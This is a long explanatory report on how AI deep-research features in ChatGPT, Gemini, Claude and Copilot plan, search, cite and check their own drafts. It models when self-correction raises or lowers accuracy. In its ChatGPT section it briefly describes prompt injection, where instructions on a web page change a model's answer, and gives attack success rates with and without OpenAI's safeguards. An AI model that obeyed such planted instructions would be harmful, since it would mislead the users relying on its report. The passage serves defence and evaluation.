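# Self-Checking in AI Deep-Research Modes and Its Effect on Accuracy

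## How deep-research modes work and where errors enter

A deep-research mode is a feature of an AI assistant that plans an investigation, runs many web searches, reads pages and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft Copilot each offer one. An ordinary chatbot produces its reply in one go, within seconds. Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent* contrasts this with a process that takes minutes, in which the system plans, searches several sources and repeats the search before writing.

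Deep-research reports look like an analyst's work but still contain errors. Developers say their systems evaluate or critique their own drafts, and users often add an instruction to cross-check. Whether checking makes a report more accurate depends on the kind of error and the evidence the check brings in.

### The parts

A large language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a vast amount of text and produces new text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Both store what they learned in numerical weights rather than in a table of facts, and both can produce a wrong figure in the same confident prose as a right one.

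Search tools give the model access to text from outside its training. The model writes a query, and the surrounding software sends it to a search engine and returns the results as text. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the toolkit to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of titles, web addresses and short snippets, while a fetch returns the content of one page. A snippet can easily lack the year, unit or qualification that appears in the next paragraph of the page.

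The context window is all the text a model can draw on while it produces a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, compares it to working memory. Its size is measured in tokens (words or fragments of words), and the newest Claude models can hold a million. The user's question, the plan and every page the system opens take up space in the window. According to Anthropic, accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, so a larger window alone does not ensure accuracy. When the text outgrows the window, software can replace the older parts with a summary, and the model then works from the summary.

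### One research run

Suppose a user asks how Company A, an invented firm, did in 2025. The system works in six stages: it plans, searches, reads, takes notes, drafts and attaches citations. Researchers divide the work in slightly different ways. The survey *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts four stages, while *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing, on which the products increasingly converge.

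Planning breaks the question into smaller ones, here perhaps about revenue, profit, products and competitors. ChatGPT may first ask the user clarifying questions, and Gemini shows its plan so the user can edit it. The errors caused by a poor plan are hard to notice. If the plan has no step on acquisitions, for example, the later stages may never find one.

The model then writes search queries for each part of the plan. In Zhang and colleagues' formal description, those queries depend on the whole plan, the current sub-question and the evidence gathered so far. Early results therefore influence later queries. For example, after the model finds one article about a boom at Company A, its next query may well be about what caused the boom rather than whether there was one.

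In the reading stage, the system opens the promising results. Some pages fail to load because the link is dead or the site blocks automated visitors, and others hold their content in video that the tool cannot process. A system can also skip this stage and rely on the snippets, which Yu and colleagues list as "surface-level skimming". Developers who use OpenAI's models can check for this in the log of a run, which records searching, opening a page and finding text within a page as separate actions, according to OpenAI's *deep research* guide. They cannot tell from the log whether the model took the right number from a page it opened.

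The system next condenses what it has read into notes, since a run may cover hundreds of pages. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that sends out several subagents, each a model with its own context window, which search in parallel and return condensed findings. Condensing makes the material shorter but can remove important qualifications. For example, "Revenue rose 37%, including the business acquired in March" can become "revenue +37%", which omits the fact that the figure includes an acquisition.

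Yu and colleagues express the drafting stage as r = f(q, D), where f is the language model, q is the question, D is the pool of evidence, and r is the report. Ideally every fact in r comes from D, but the model also contains information from its training, and nothing in the formula keeps that information out of the report.

Citations may be added last, as in Anthropic's design, where a separate agent goes through the finished report and the documents to find places for them. OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API* lists the fields in each citation as the start and end of a stretch of report text, the source's title and its web address. None of these fields identifies the passage on the page that is supposed to support the sentence.

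A link can also be right by luck. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term "post-rationalization" for cases in which a model produces an answer from its training and then attaches a document that happens to agree. In their example, a model asked for Germany's capital answers "Berlin" from its weights. It may then cite a page that names Berlin as the capital or, through the same shallow matching, a page about Berlin's nightlife. A system that adds links late has not necessarily done this, since its draft may rest on pages it did read, but a reader who sees only the link cannot tell whether it has.

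### Five ways for one sentence to fail

The finished report on Company A contains this invented sentence, with a link behind it:

> Company A's revenue rose 37% in 2025.

A claim is a single statement in a report that can be true or false by itself. Many sentences contain more than one. For example, "The company was founded in 2004 and is headquartered in San Francisco" contains two claims, and a check has to test them separately.

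The 37% may be *made up*. No page the system opened contains a growth rate for Company A, but the outline required one, so the model supplied it. Yu and colleagues call this "synthesis hallucination" and connect it with reports that must follow a structure the evidence can't fill.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a model might write a precise number instead of leaving a gap. The first is that initial training fits a model to patterns in a large body of text, and some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern. The paper proves that, apart from some correction terms, a model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying statements as valid or invalid. Without a pattern to learn, the model classifies statements poorly and therefore generates errors too. If a fifth of birthday facts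 appear exactly once in the training text, the model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong at this stage. The second reason lies in later training and testing. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always answers outscores one that sometimes answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues extend the analysis to models with search. One company's growth in one year, much like a birthday, follows little pattern, and the precision of a figure such as "37%" is no sign that it came from a source.

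With a *misread source*, the linked page is genuine and correct, but the model misreports what is on it. Here, the page lists revenue growth of 17% and profit growth of 37%, and the model took the number from the wrong line. It could just as easily have taken the figure for the wrong year or for a single division. *SEVA* (2026), which presents a system for checking claims against sources, gives the example of a claim about 500 participants from 12 countries, where the source has 500 volunteers from 8 nations. Because the number of participants is right, a quick check can miss the wrong number of countries.

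A *wrong source* is harder to see. The system correctly copied 37% from the linked news article, but the article's writer made a mistake, and the company's accounts show 27%. The error entered during the search, when the system either did not look for the accounts or found them and ignored the conflict. Yu and colleagues describe agents that rely on whichever source came early or stood out. Human testers at Anthropic noticed a similar problem in early versions of Claude's research feature, which chose content farms (sites that mass-produce pages to rank well in search) over more authoritative sources that ranked lower. Anthropic then added guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions.

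A system can also make a *wrong calculation* from correct numbers. Suppose a page gives revenue of $63 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2025, but no growth rate. The correct rate is about 59%, which is the $37 million increase divided by the 2024 figure. A system that divides by the 2025 figure instead gets 37%. Some systems can run code to do the calculation, which helps prevent arithmetic errors but doesn't stop them from choosing the wrong denominator.

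The last error is the *left-out fact*. Revenue did rise 37%, and the linked accounts contain that number. Two paragraphs later, the accounts attribute nearly all of the increase to the purchase of a competitor, without which revenue would have grown 3%. Someone who reads only the sentence will conclude that Company A sold far more of its products. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar category, in which the system retrieves relevant evidence and then underuses it. The system can also leave out a fact because it stops searching before reaching it.

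Any of these errors can spread when later steps build on the false content, which Zhan and colleagues call "propagation." If a made-up 37% surge enters the notes early, the system may go on to search for explanations, compare the figure with competitors' growth and recommend the shares. By then, several other sentences agree with the error, and some of them have valid links.

Published classifications mostly sort failures by the part of the process that went wrong. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) distinguishes 14 failure modes under reasoning, retrieval and generation. This helps engineers repair the system, but a reader has only the sentence and the link, so the five errors above are grouped by what a reader would find when trying to verify a statement. They exclude failures that make a report less useful without making any statement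 in it false or misleading, such as ignoring a user's request to cover only European companies.

### Supported claims and true claims

A claim is supported if the reader can find it in the cited source, even if the source is wrong. A factual error is a false claim, whether or not a source supports it. People often confuse support with truth, and the example shows that the two can differ.

| Error | Does the linked source support "37%"? | Is the claim true? |
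|---|---|---|
| Made-up figure | No | No, except by luck |
| Misread source | No | No |
| Wrong source | Yes | No |
| Wrong calculation | No, the page's figures give 59% | No |
| Left-out fact | Yes | Yes, but misleading |

Researchers deliberately separate whether a source supports a claim from whether the claim is true. The rating guidelines in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) instruct human raters to ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy and leave that to a separate task. This is sensible, since comparing two texts is much easier than establishing what happened. But it means a report can score perfectly on support and still be wrong if its sources are wrong.

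A report may also cite the wrong page for a true claim, even though the system retrieved another page that supports it. Zhan and colleagues call this misattribution. The report contains no factual error, but a reader who follows the link won't find support for the claim.

The sentence is strictly true despite the omitted fact, so a test that counts false claims will pass it. The omission leads to a factual error only when the report goes further and states, for example, that demand for Company A's products surged.

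### Four kinds of check

A self-check is any step in which a system examines its own output, before or after delivering it. The term covers very different procedures, so readers can't infer much from the label alone. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents* that self-critique, search and memory do not by themselves guarantee that anyone has independently checked a claim. It helps to ask what information a check uses that the draft did not already contain.

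Researchers use the term "intrinsic self-correction" when a model rereads and revises its draft without new evidence to check it against. The model could catch an error in a calculation from two revenue figures if the draft includes both, or notice that a figure such as 37% contradicts another sentence. It has little basis for detecting a made-up figure that is consistent with the rest of the draft.

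Comparing the claim with the page it cites is the natural way to catch a made-up figure or a misread source, and it can expose the wrong calculation if the check includes redoing the division. It won't catch the wrong source, because the article does contain the 37% figure. It will also miss the left-out fact unless the check covers the surrounding paragraphs and how they affect the meaning of the number.

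When the system searches again, it writes new queries about the claim and looks for other pages, ideally Company A's own accounts. It may then find that the article was wrong, or that an acquisition explains the growth. It can also find five more articles that copied the first and so add no independent evidence.

Finally, a system can compare runs or models. It may research the same question several times and look for figures that change between runs, or have a second model, called a reviewer model, examine and revise the draft. Comparing runs could expose a made-up figure that comes out as 37% in one run and 22% in the next, but not an error that every run copies from the same article.

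## What ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot do to check their reports

Developers can build checking into a deep-research mode in three ways. They can train the model to check its work, tell it to do so in the prompt it receives at the start of a run, or add a separate stage in which the software sends the draft to a model for review. Only the separate stage is certain to happen on every run. Training and instructions make checking more likely, but the model can still skip it, and the finished report may look the same either way.

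OpenAI and Google mostly describe training when they explain how their products check reports. Anthropic describes prompts and a separate citation stage, and Microsoft describes a reviewer model that revises the draft. The companies also designed these checks for different purposes, and in several cases the purpose isn't to improve accuracy.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) promised users a "well-documented, verified answer" but described no step that verifies it. The closest it came was saying that the model learned through reinforcement learning to plan and carry out a series of searches, "backtracking and reacting to real-time information where necessary". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. If going back to a page to confirm a number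 tends to raise the score, the model may learn to do that without anyone writing a rule that outsiders could read.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a safety document from the same month, says that a separate reasoning model graded each training response against either a known answer or a rubric (a list of criteria). This checking happened before the product was released. A grader that has the right answer can easily spot a wrong growth rate, but nobody has an answer key for a user's question about Company A. The launch version also used a second model, the small o3-mini, during live runs, but its documented job was to summarize the main model's reasoning, not to review the report.

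Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product, explained this approach in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. They argued that "you get what you optimize for", so a model trained directly on the finished task should do much better than several models joined together without training for it. This is a reasonable case against adding an off-the-shelf reviewer, but it also shows the limit of training, because the model gets better at whatever the grader rewards. If a rubric doesn't mention acquisitions, a model gets no reward for discovering that Company A bought a competitor.

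OpenAI acknowledged that deep research could still invent facts or draw wrong conclusions, though less often than existing ChatGPT models in its internal tests. It also warned that deep research "may struggle with distinguishing authoritative information from rumors" and often failed to convey uncertainty accurately. Both problems limit what a check can do. A system that can't distinguish a rumor from a company's financial accounts may find the correct figure and still choose the wrong one. If it also states doubtful and solid claims in the same tone, readers can't tell which ones to look up.

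A test result in the system card also supports this, but only loosely, because the test, BBQ, measures stereotyping and has little to do with web research. Some BBQ questions are ambiguous, so the correct answer is "unknown". The deep-research model chose correctly 95% of the time when a question had a clear answer, but only 63% of the time on the ambiguous ones, because it chose "unknown" too rarely. This is what one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument about tests that reward guessing.

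According to the system card, OpenAI relies mainly on search to reduce made-up facts, and later training may also reward factual answers. OpenAI tested the model on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, and reported fewer errors than with earlier models. Some answers marked wrong were correct. For example, the model might list more of a famous person's children than an outdated answer key did. The comparison can't isolate the effect of checking, because the deep-research model had both search and different training.

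OpenAI trained its deep-research model to resist prompt injection, in which instructions on a web page cause a model to change its answer. It also compared versions of the model with and without its safeguards. Without them, five kinds of text-based attack succeeded between 1.5% and 4% of the time. With them, four never succeeded in about 200 attempts each, and the fifth succeeded 0.5% of the time. Users would learn much more from a similar comparison for factual errors than from the word "verified".

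### What happens around the ChatGPT research run

OpenAI's *deep research* guide for developers lists three steps in ChatGPT's process. One model asks clarifying questions, a model of the same kind rewrites the request in more detail, and the deep-research model does the research and returns the report. The guide lists no review after that. Its sample prompt for the rewriting step includes a preference for official websites over aggregators and "SEO-heavy blogs", and for original papers over summaries of them. These preferences could steer the system toward Company A's accounts before it writes anything, but they provide no way to detect a number that the model later copies from the wrong line.

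In February 2026, MacRumors (2026) reported that ChatGPT's deep research "cross-checks claims", which suggests that every claim goes through a checking procedure. OpenAI describes no such procedure in its launch post or in the three-step process, though the model may well compare sources as it works.

An update on February 10, 2026 prompted that coverage. It moved deep research from o3 and o4-mini to GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*. OpenAI promised "more accurate, credible reports with greater control" in its release note, reposted in Devicebase's *Updates to deep research* (2026). That control lets users edit the research plan, interrupt a run and choose which websites the system searches.

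The choice of websites is the change most likely to affect accuracy. According to OpenAI's current help article, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users can limit research to the sites they list or have the system favor those sites while still searching the rest of the web. If a user limits the search to the regulator's site where Company A files its accounts, the system can no longer copy 37% from a mistaken news article. But it can still misread the accounts, and it can't find an outside analyst who disputes them. Favoring the regulator's site without excluding others is probably better for most questions, although the system could then find the mistaken article again.

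By late 2026 it is hard to tell which OpenAI model wrote a given report. OpenAI's help article, as of late November, mentions only "the latest models" and says users can pick an older one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* records that deep research also came to ChatGPT Work and Codex, the company's tools for longer work tasks and coding, on September 9. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 in ordinary chat on October 7, but the entry in its *ChatGPT release notes* doesn't mention deep research, and Work and Codex have their own set of models. An August copy of the developer guide still listed deep-research versions of o3 and o4-mini. An experiment on "OpenAI deep research" may therefore have tested a model that few ChatGPT users now encounter.

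OpenAI's instructions leave the final check to the user. According to the help article, reports include citations "so you can verify the information", and the report view also shows a list of sources and a history of the research. OpenAI Academy, the company's training site, tells users to "validate key claims, inspect citations" once the report arrives. It also suggests ways to make this easier, such as asking the system to point out weak or conflicting evidence, or to separate a vendor's marketing claims from documented evidence.

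### Self-checks in OpenAI's advice to developers

OpenAI recommends self-checks to companies that build products on its models, and gives them sample prompts. The prompts show what OpenAI means by a self-check, though they aren't ChatGPT's own instructions.

*GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, 2025) includes a self-check prompt for legal, financial and other high-risk answers. The model rereads its answer for unstated assumptions, overly strong language and "specific numbers or claims not grounded in context". If it finds any, it should "soften or qualify them" and state its assumptions. If it finds the made-up 37%, for example, it might write "Revenue appears to have risen by about 37%", which warns the reader but keeps the invented number. The prompt doesn't include an instruction to search for the real one.

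The same guide contains a long sample prompt for a web research agent, which ends with a "quick completeness pass". In this pass, the model checks whether it answered every part of the question, included an explanation and a concrete detail in each major section, and covered trade-offs. None of these checks tests whether the report's claims are true. Asking for a concrete detail in every section might encourage a model to add one that isn't in the evidence, although the prompt adds "when possible" and elsewhere forbids inventing facts.

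The useful factual checks in Singh and Okcular's prompt come earlier, during the research. The prompt instructs the model to run follow-up searches to "resolve disagreements, or confirm the most important claims" and to find several sources for key claims where possible. For news, the model should also compare the publication date with the date of the event. An agent following these instructions could catch the mistaken article about Company A, because it would look for a second source and might find the accounts.

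Later guides follow a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.4* lists default additions for research prompts that cover a research mode, citation rules and what to do when a search finds nothing. It lists a "verification_loop" under a different category, work with many tools or steps that depend on one another. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, from December 2026, has a general prompt that tells the model to "check that your work fully satisfies what the user asked for" and to finish any remaining verification. A report can satisfy the request and still contain a wrong number, so how much this instruction helps depends on whether the model recognizes that the number needs verifying.

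### Gemini

Google's product page, *Gemini Deep Research*, lists report writing among the abilities Google trained into its models. According to the page, while writing a report, Gemini evaluates the information, looks for "key themes and inconsistencies" and performs "multiple passes of self-critique to enhance clarity and detail".

According to the final phrase, the critique is meant to improve clarity and detail, not accuracy. A pass for clarity could turn a rough note about revenue into a well-organized paragraph without checking the 37% figure. A pass for detail might add the missing acquisition if the model still has that information, or it might add unsupported specifics. Google doesn't disclose how many passes the system makes, what criteria it applies or how often a pass changes a fact.

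It also leaves open whether the model consults its sources during these passes. The sources may well be available, since Google pairs a million-token context window with a system that retrieves earlier material from the session. By comparing the draft with that material, the model could find that the page gives 17% rather than 37%, whereas only rereading the draft would be intrinsic self-correction.

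Looking for inconsistencies is closer to fact-checking. Google's model also does this during the research, when it reviews what it has gathered and identifies "missing information and discrepancies". If it has opened both the news article with 37% and the accounts with 27%, the conflict could prompt another search. If it has found only the article, there is no discrepancy to detect. Google also describes a trade-off between thoroughness, computing and the user's waiting time, so the system won't necessarily pursue every discrepancy it finds.

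Google has changed the model behind Deep Research several times. The feature launched in December 2024 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, then moved to an experimental "thinking" version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google credits thinking models with "self-reflection and planning" and says the newer Gemini 3 improved every stage of research. Here again, Google attributes better reports to the model as a whole rather than to a separate checker.

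In April 2026, Google released two new agents for developers, both built with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Haas and Tadepalli (2026), in *Deep Research Max*, say that the more thorough one uses extra computing to "iteratively reason, search and refine the final report". This description is more promising than the one on the product page because it puts searching and refining in the same loop, and an agent that searches the web while revising can add evidence that the draft lacked. They also write that Google taught Deep Research to use a wide range of sources and to weigh conflicting evidence.

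How the agent weighs that evidence has not been disclosed. Haas and Tadepalli claim "rigorous factuality" and report that Deep Research Max finds important nuances that the December 2025 release often overlooked. If so, it should leave out fewer facts such as Company A's acquisition. But their comparison of the new and old Deep Research agents uses an overall win rate from an internal test. A report can win by being more complete or better written, so the win rate doesn't measure how many false claims the refinement removed.

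In *Gemini Deep Research agent*, its developer documentation, Google says a typical task on the standard agent might use about 80 searches, 250,000 input tokens and 60,000 output tokens. A demanding task on Deep Research Max might use up to 160 searches, 900,000 input tokens and 80,000 output tokens. That is up to twice the searches and 3.6 times the input, for only a third more output. The comparison isn't exact because the tasks differ in difficulty, but most of the added work goes into searching and processing material. The figures don't separate searches that verify a claim from searches on new subtopics.

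Google had not listed a Gemini 4 version of the research agent by November 1, 2026. The documentation lists only the two April agents, but its example for follow-up questions uses a Gemini 4 model, so a developer could have one model research the report and a newer one answer questions about it. Google's example only asks the newer model to "elaborate on the second point", which is not an independent review. Google says the agents share their infrastructure with the Gemini app but doesn't say which version the app uses. The app's product page still lists Gemini 3.

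Google gives developers one piece of advice that deals directly with made-up figures, which is to tell the agent that if figures for 2025 aren't available, it should "explicitly state they are projections or unavailable rather than estimating". In the Company A report, the model could then say that a growth rate is unavailable where it might otherwise invent one. This is still only an instruction, and the user has to know to add it. Google also recommends reviewing the citations, in its case to protect against malicious web pages.

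### Claude

Claude's research feature has a lead agent, subagents and a separate citation step, which is more parts than Google or OpenAI describes for theirs. Anthropic relies on prompts to guide most of the agents' judgments about evidence, so having several agents doesn't mean that one verifies the others' findings.

The main checks take place during the search. After each result, a subagent writes out its reasoning to "evaluate quality, identify gaps, and refine their next query". The lead agent later combines the subagents' findings and can order more research if they seem insufficient. For example, if a subagent reports a growth rate for Company A but no cause, the lead agent could send another subagent to find the cause. The lead agent is less likely to question a growth rate that comes with a plausible explanation.

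Anthropic has published example prompts from the system in its Cookbook, an open collection of samples for developers. The company modeled its prompts on how skilled people do research, including "carefully evaluating the quality of sources" and changing the search as new information comes in. It prefers "good heuristics rather than rigid rules", a sensible choice for open-ended work. A rule such as "always use the company's accounts" would be useless for a firm that doesn't publish any. But a heuristic can fail without anyone noticing, since Anthropic describes nothing that stops a subagent from using a poor source after reading the advice.

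The division of labor also makes some cross-checks less likely. In early versions, vague instructions led several subagents to do the same research. On a question about the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic treated the duplication as waste and taught the lead agent to give each subagent a clearly defined task. This saves a lot of work, but if only one subagent looks up a company's revenue, there is no second figure to compare it with.

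In the version Anthropic described, the subagents also couldn't coordinate with one another, and the lead agent couldn't redirect them while they were running. Suppose the subagent researching revenue finds the 37% and the one researching acquisitions finds the purchase that explains it. Only the lead agent can connect the two facts, and only if the subagents' condensed findings retain enough detail.

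At the end, Anthropic's CitationAgent adds links. Its task is "to identify specific locations for citations", which Anthropic says ensures that the system properly attributes all claims. This is useful, but finding the page a statement came from does not test whether the statement is true. A fact-checker would also ask whether the page is right, whether a better source disagrees and whether the sentence omits something important.

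For Company A, the CitationAgent could do its job perfectly by linking to the mistaken article. A made-up figure should be harder to handle, because no document contains it. Anthropic doesn't explain whether the agent then removes the claim, leaves it without a link or attaches the closest page it can find. Attaching the closest page would be the worst option, because the link would make an invented number look sourced. Separate experiments test how accurate such links are in practice.

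Anthropic used a more explicit check while developing the system. An LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of others, scored reports for factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. Anthropic tried several specialized judges, but one judge with a single prompt agreed best with people. "Factual accuracy" meant that claims matched their sources, so the score measured what this report calls support, not truth. Engineers used the judge to compare versions of the system, and Anthropic doesn't describe it as a step in users' runs.

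Anthropic reports that a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. It attributes such gains mainly to the number of tokens the agents can use. Its example is a search for every board member of the technology companies in the S&P 500. A search that large benefits from many agents even if none of them checks another's work.

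Both models have long had newer versions. The system Anthropic described also had to protect its plan from a 200,000-token limit, far below the limit of the newest Claude models. The account is best read as a description of the design, not as evidence of which model handles a report in late 2026.

### Copilot

Microsoft has the clearest example of a separate checking stage. Researcher, its deep-research agent for Microsoft 365 Copilot, originally used one model to plan, search and write. On March 30, 2026, the company added two features that use several models. A Microsoft employee announced them in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026).

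In Microsoft's Critique feature, one model plans the task, searches repeatedly and writes a draft. A reviewer model then examines the draft and produces an improved version, which becomes the final report. Microsoft uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI but doesn't specify in its announcement which company's model writes and which reviews. It says the design allows the roles to change and expand.

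The reviewer uses a rubric to check whether the sources are reputable and suitable for the subject, whether the report fully answers the request, and whether every key claim has a reliable source and a precise citation. The third check is what gauravanand calls "Strict Evidence Grounding Enforcement". The rubric goes further than the other products' documented checks because it covers whether a source is trustworthy as well as whether a claim has a source.

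In the Company A example, a good reviewer could flag a figure that came from a news article when it should have come from the accounts, or a made-up number with no source. It's less clear whether it would catch a misread source, because Microsoft doesn't disclose whether the reviewer opens the cited pages, reads saved copies or sees only the draft and its links. If it sees only the draft and its links, it could judge the accounts to be a reliable source but miss that the figure in them is 17%.

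In the announcement, gauravanand attributes the improvement in citations mainly to "better use of existing sources" rather than a wider range of them. This suggests that the reviewer mostly works with the sources the first model found. If the first model never found Company A's accounts, the reviewer might point out the weak source but have nothing better to replace it with.

It is also unclear how much the reviewer can rewrite. Microsoft doesn't want it to become "a second author", yet the reviewer generates the enhanced report. Rewriting more freely gives it more chances to add errors, and the announcement doesn't mention a further check on the revised text or explain which claims count as "key". In Microsoft's own benchmark test, Critique improved factual accuracy, but it improved breadth and presentation more.

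The other feature, Council, compares complete reports. An Anthropic model and an OpenAI model research the same question at the same time, and each writes its own report. A judge model then writes a cover letter describing where the reports agree, where they differ and what each one adds. The comparison includes differences in magnitude. If one report gives Company A's growth as 37% and the other as 27%, the user should learn about the conflict without comparing the reports themselves.

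Council doesn't necessarily resolve that conflict. gauravanand describes a judge that summarizes and compares, but doesn't run a new search to check which figure is right. Even when the models agree, both may have found the same mistaken article. For an important decision, the disagreements are probably the most useful part of the output, because they give the user a short list of claims to check.

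Critique was set to run by default when Researcher's model selector is on "Auto", while users have to select Council themselves. When Microsoft announced them, both were available through Frontier, its early-access program.

### The four products compared

| Product | Models the maker names | Documented check | How the maker adds it | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "The latest models" in late 2026; GPT-5.2 from February 2026 | Backtracking during research; the user verifies the finished report | Training | The current model's name; whether it rechecks claims before finishing |
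| Gemini | Gemini 3 for the app; Gemini 3.1 Pro for the April 2026 developer agents | Self-critique for "clarity and detail"; looking for discrepancies; repeated refinement in Deep Research Max | Training | The number of passes; whether they return to the sources; the app's exact version |
| Claude | Opus 4 with Sonnet 4 subagents in the original system | Subagents evaluate search results; the CitationAgent places links | Prompts, plus a separate stage for citations | What happens to a claim that no document supports |
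| Copilot Researcher | Anthropic and OpenAI models, versions not given | Critique reviews sources, completeness and grounding; Council compares two reports | Separate stages | Which model reviews; whether the reviewer or judge opens the cited pages |

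## When a second look raises accuracy and when it lowers it

A self-check will flag some correct claims along with the wrong ones. Revising the report may then fix errors, but it may also make correct claims false. Accuracy rises only if revision corrects more claims than it makes false.

### Counting repairs and damage

Suppose a draft contains 1,000 claims, 600 of them correct. A check flags 200 of the 400 wrong claims, and revision corrects 100 of those. The check also flags 30 of the 600 correct claims (5%), and revision makes 18 of those wrong (60%). The net gain is 82 correct claims, which raises accuracy from 60% to 68.2%.

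A better draft, with 900 correct claims, has only 100 wrong ones for the same check to find. The check flags 50 of them, and revision fixes 25. It also flags 45 of the correct claims, and revision makes 27 of those wrong, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.8%.

To work this out for any draft, let p be the share of claims that are correct at first. The detection rate d is the share of wrong claims that the check flags, and the repair rate r is the share of those that revision makes correct. The false-alarm rate f is the share of correct claims that the check flags, and s is the share of those that revision spoils. A correct claim stays correct unless the check flags it and revision spoils it, so these claims contribute p(1 − fs) to the new total. A wrong claim becomes correct only if the check flags it and revision repairs it, which adds (1 − p)dr:

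> new accuracy = p(1 − fs) + (1 − p)dr

The check helps only if (1 − p)dr is greater than pfs. The two are equal when p = dr/(dr + fs), the break-even point. In the example, dr is 0.25 and fs is 0.03, so the break-even point is 0.25/0.28, or about 89%.

The repair rate is below 100% because noticing an error is easier than knowing the right answer. A system might correctly flag Company A's made-up 37% growth but replace it with an equally unfounded 32%, so the claim is still false. False alarms are often harmless because the system reopens the accounts, finds the figure there and leaves the sentence unchanged.

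*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent formula with only two rates, the share of right answers a model keeps (1 − fs) and the share of wrong answers it fixes (dr). *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) applies the same accounting to any step that changes an answer, provided that success is judged by the same standard before and after. For a research report, that standard can be either whether its claims are true or whether they are supported.

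### Why a better draft is easier to harm

A more accurate draft has fewer errors for a check to fix and more correct claims for it to spoil. Reitich expresses this as a multiplier, p/(1 − p), where p is the draft's accuracy. To break even on a draft that is 75% accurate, the share of wrong claims that a check fixes must be three times the share of correct claims it spoils. At 95% accuracy, it must be 19 times. A check that spoils more than one in 19 correct claims will therefore lower the accuracy of a 95% accurate draft even if it fixes every error.

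Older experiments on reconsidering answers fit this pattern. On a set of school mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo changed only 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 8.3% for Llama 3 8B. Yet GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, while Llama's rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. The break-even point, the initial accuracy at which corrections and new errors cancel out, was about 88% for GPT-4 Turbo and 84% for Llama, so GPT-4 Turbo started above its own and Llama well below. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials-science reasoning, self-correction lowered five models' accuracy more on easy questions (2.6%) than on hard ones (1.1%).

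The example so far assumes the same detection rate for both drafts, which is probably too high for the 90% draft. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote answers with 15 that judged them, and found that judges had more trouble detecting stronger writers' errors. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot. If the detection rate in the example dropped from 50% to 30% on the 90% draft, accuracy would end at 88.8% instead of 89.8%.

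When a draft is already strong, avoiding false alarms improves accuracy more than catching extra errors. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 2% would raise the 90% draft to 91.4%. Getting about the same result by catching more errors would require raising the detection rate from 50% to 80%. Telling the model to be more critical is a poor way to get this improvement, since it tends to increase both correct flags and false alarms. When Yang and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to look for errors, rather than just asking it the question again, the share of wrong answers it fixed rose from 29.3% to 48.7% on average, but the share of right answers it kept fell from 90.9% to 67.8%.

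Extra input can also make a check more likely to introduce errors. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 working programs that it had written. The model broke 28 of them, but it broke 100 when it also received a program-writing aid from another model, Mistral. Because every program worked at the start, the experiment can't show how many broken programs the same aid would have fixed.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that if the rates stay constant, repeating the check moves accuracy toward the break-even point, dr/(dr + fs), wherever it started. In the example, the 60% draft rises to 68.2%, then 74.1%, and approaches 89%, while the 90% draft falls slowly toward the same value. Their predictions closely matched five rounds of self-correction, but they tested only models revising answers without outside feedback. In a report,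 the errors that survive one check are probably the ones the check is worst at finding, so later rounds may achieve less than constant rates would predict.

### Where research reports start

Nobody has measured all four rates for the commercial deep-research modes, so their break-even points cannot be calculated. Rough figures do exist for the starting accuracy of their reports. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that readers could not verify 10–20% of the claims in AI-written financial reports from their citations. That leaves 80–90% supported, close to the break-even point in the invented example.

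Some unsupported claims are true, however. One report correctly gave the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys as $35 billion but cited a page that had never existed. It needed a new link, and rewriting the price could only create an error. Another report gave the wrong date for the end of a British competition investigation into Amazon, although the page it cited had the right one, so rewriting the date could fix the error.

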